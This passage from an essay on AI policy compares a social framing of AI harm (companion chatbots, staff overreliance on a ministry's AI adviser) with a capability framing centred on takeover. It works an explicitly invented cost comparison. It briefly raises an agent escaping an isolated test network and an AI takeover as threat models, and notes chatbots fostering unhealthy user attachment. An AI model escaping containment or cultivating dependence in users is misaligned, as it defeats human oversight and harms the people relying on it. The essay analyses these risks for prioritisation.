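But someone has to work out which precautions matter. A team is unlikely to isolate its test network properly unless it has thought about what a capable agent would do if it could get out. Swoboda and colleagues argue more generally that learning which human weaknesses are dangerous may require studying extreme scenarios. They add that if every possible failure counts as human frailty, the first claim becomes true by definition and doesn't help anyone decide what to do.

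Some human weaknesses may also be impossible to remove. Companies can train engineers to check a network, but they can't train people not to be lonely, or easily stop them from trusting an adviser who has usually been right. People who hold the social framing see this as a reason to change the product, not just warn the user.

### An invented comparison

Suppose a foundation has £10 million to spend and must choose between making companion chatbots safer and reducing the chance of an AI takeover. All the figures here are invented. Over the next decade, chatbots will leave 50 million people worse off, and each will lose the equivalent of a tenth of a year of healthy life, or 5 million healthy years in total. Spending the £10 million on chatbot safety would prevent 1 per cent of that harm, saving 50,000 healthy years.

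A takeover would kill 8 billion people with an average of 40 years left, a loss of 320 billion years. The foundation thinks there is a 1 per cent chance of this happening, so the expected loss is 3.2 billion years. It also thinks that its money would remove just 0.001 per cent of that risk:

320 billion × 0.01 × 0.00001 = 32,000 years saved

On these figures, the foundation should choose the chatbots, even though the expected loss from a takeover is 640 times as large. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

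| Assumption changed | Years saved by takeover work | Better use of the money |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32,000 | Chatbots |
| Chance of takeover is 10%, not 1% | 320,000 | Takeover |
| Chance of takeover is 0.01% | 320 | Chatbots |
| The money removes 0.01% of the takeover risk, not 0.001% | 320,000 | Takeover |
| The money has no effect on the takeover risk | 0 | Chatbots |
| Extinction counts as 100 times worse because of lost future generations | 3.2 million | Takeover |

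With the other starting assumptions unchanged, the ranking switches at a takeover probability of about 1.6 per cent. Carlsmith's estimates ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent depending on his inputs, so two careful people could easily reach different rankings. The chatbot estimate is also uncertain. If chatbots harmed 5 million people instead of 50 million, the money spent on them would save only 5,000 years, and takeover work would rank first even with the other starting assumptions unchanged.

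How much weight to give extinction is a moral question. Some people count only those alive when it happens, while others also count all the people who would never be born. Counting future generations makes even a tiny reduction in risk look enormously valuable, but it adds no value to a project that has no effect on the risk. It also makes mistakes look worse. For example, safety research could increase the risk if it also made AI more useful and sped up its development.

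The calculation treats the two projects as separate, which may be wrong. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that present harms from AI can make other threats to humanity more likely or harder to deal with. Suppose the chatbot project also taught officials to check AI advice, and this removed 0.001 per cent of the takeover risk. It would save 82,000 years, and the foundation would have a stronger reason to choose it. The paper describes possible connections but doesn't estimate their size, so any figure for this benefit would be a guess.

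### What each framing tends to miss

People who focus on capability tend to miss harm from models that aren't especially capable. GPT-4o is old and fairly weak by 2026 standards, yet it had some of the most devoted users, and most of the spiral personas ran on it. A small company can build an intimate chatbot on a free, older model without coming near the thresholds in SB 53. People with this focus can also miss harm that users enjoy, because there is no break-in to investigate and users often give good ratings.

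People who focus on relationships with AI tend to miss systems that nobody talks to. Labels and break reminders do nothing about an agent running inside a company's network. Rules about AI companionship may also lead officials to look mainly at children and lonely people, when the person whose trust matters most could be a senior engineer with access to a model's weights.

The housing ministry's AI adviser could escape attention under both framings. SB 243 exempts chatbots that serve only a business's operational purposes, and nobody at the ministry thinks of the adviser as a friend. SB 53 would require a report only after a serious incident, and there might never be one. OpenAI's emotional reliance test measures unhealthy attachment, not whether staff have stopped checking drafts. Specialists in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* ranked overreliance and unsafe use eighth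 among their concerns but 20th out of 24 for severity, so an agency that funded work by severity alone would probably address it late.

The ministry could measure the problem with little effort by recording how often staff change or reject the AI's advice, and by occasionally giving them a draft with a deliberate mistake. If staff caught nine in ten of these mistakes one year and five in ten the next, the minister would have a warning while she still had analysts who could act on it.
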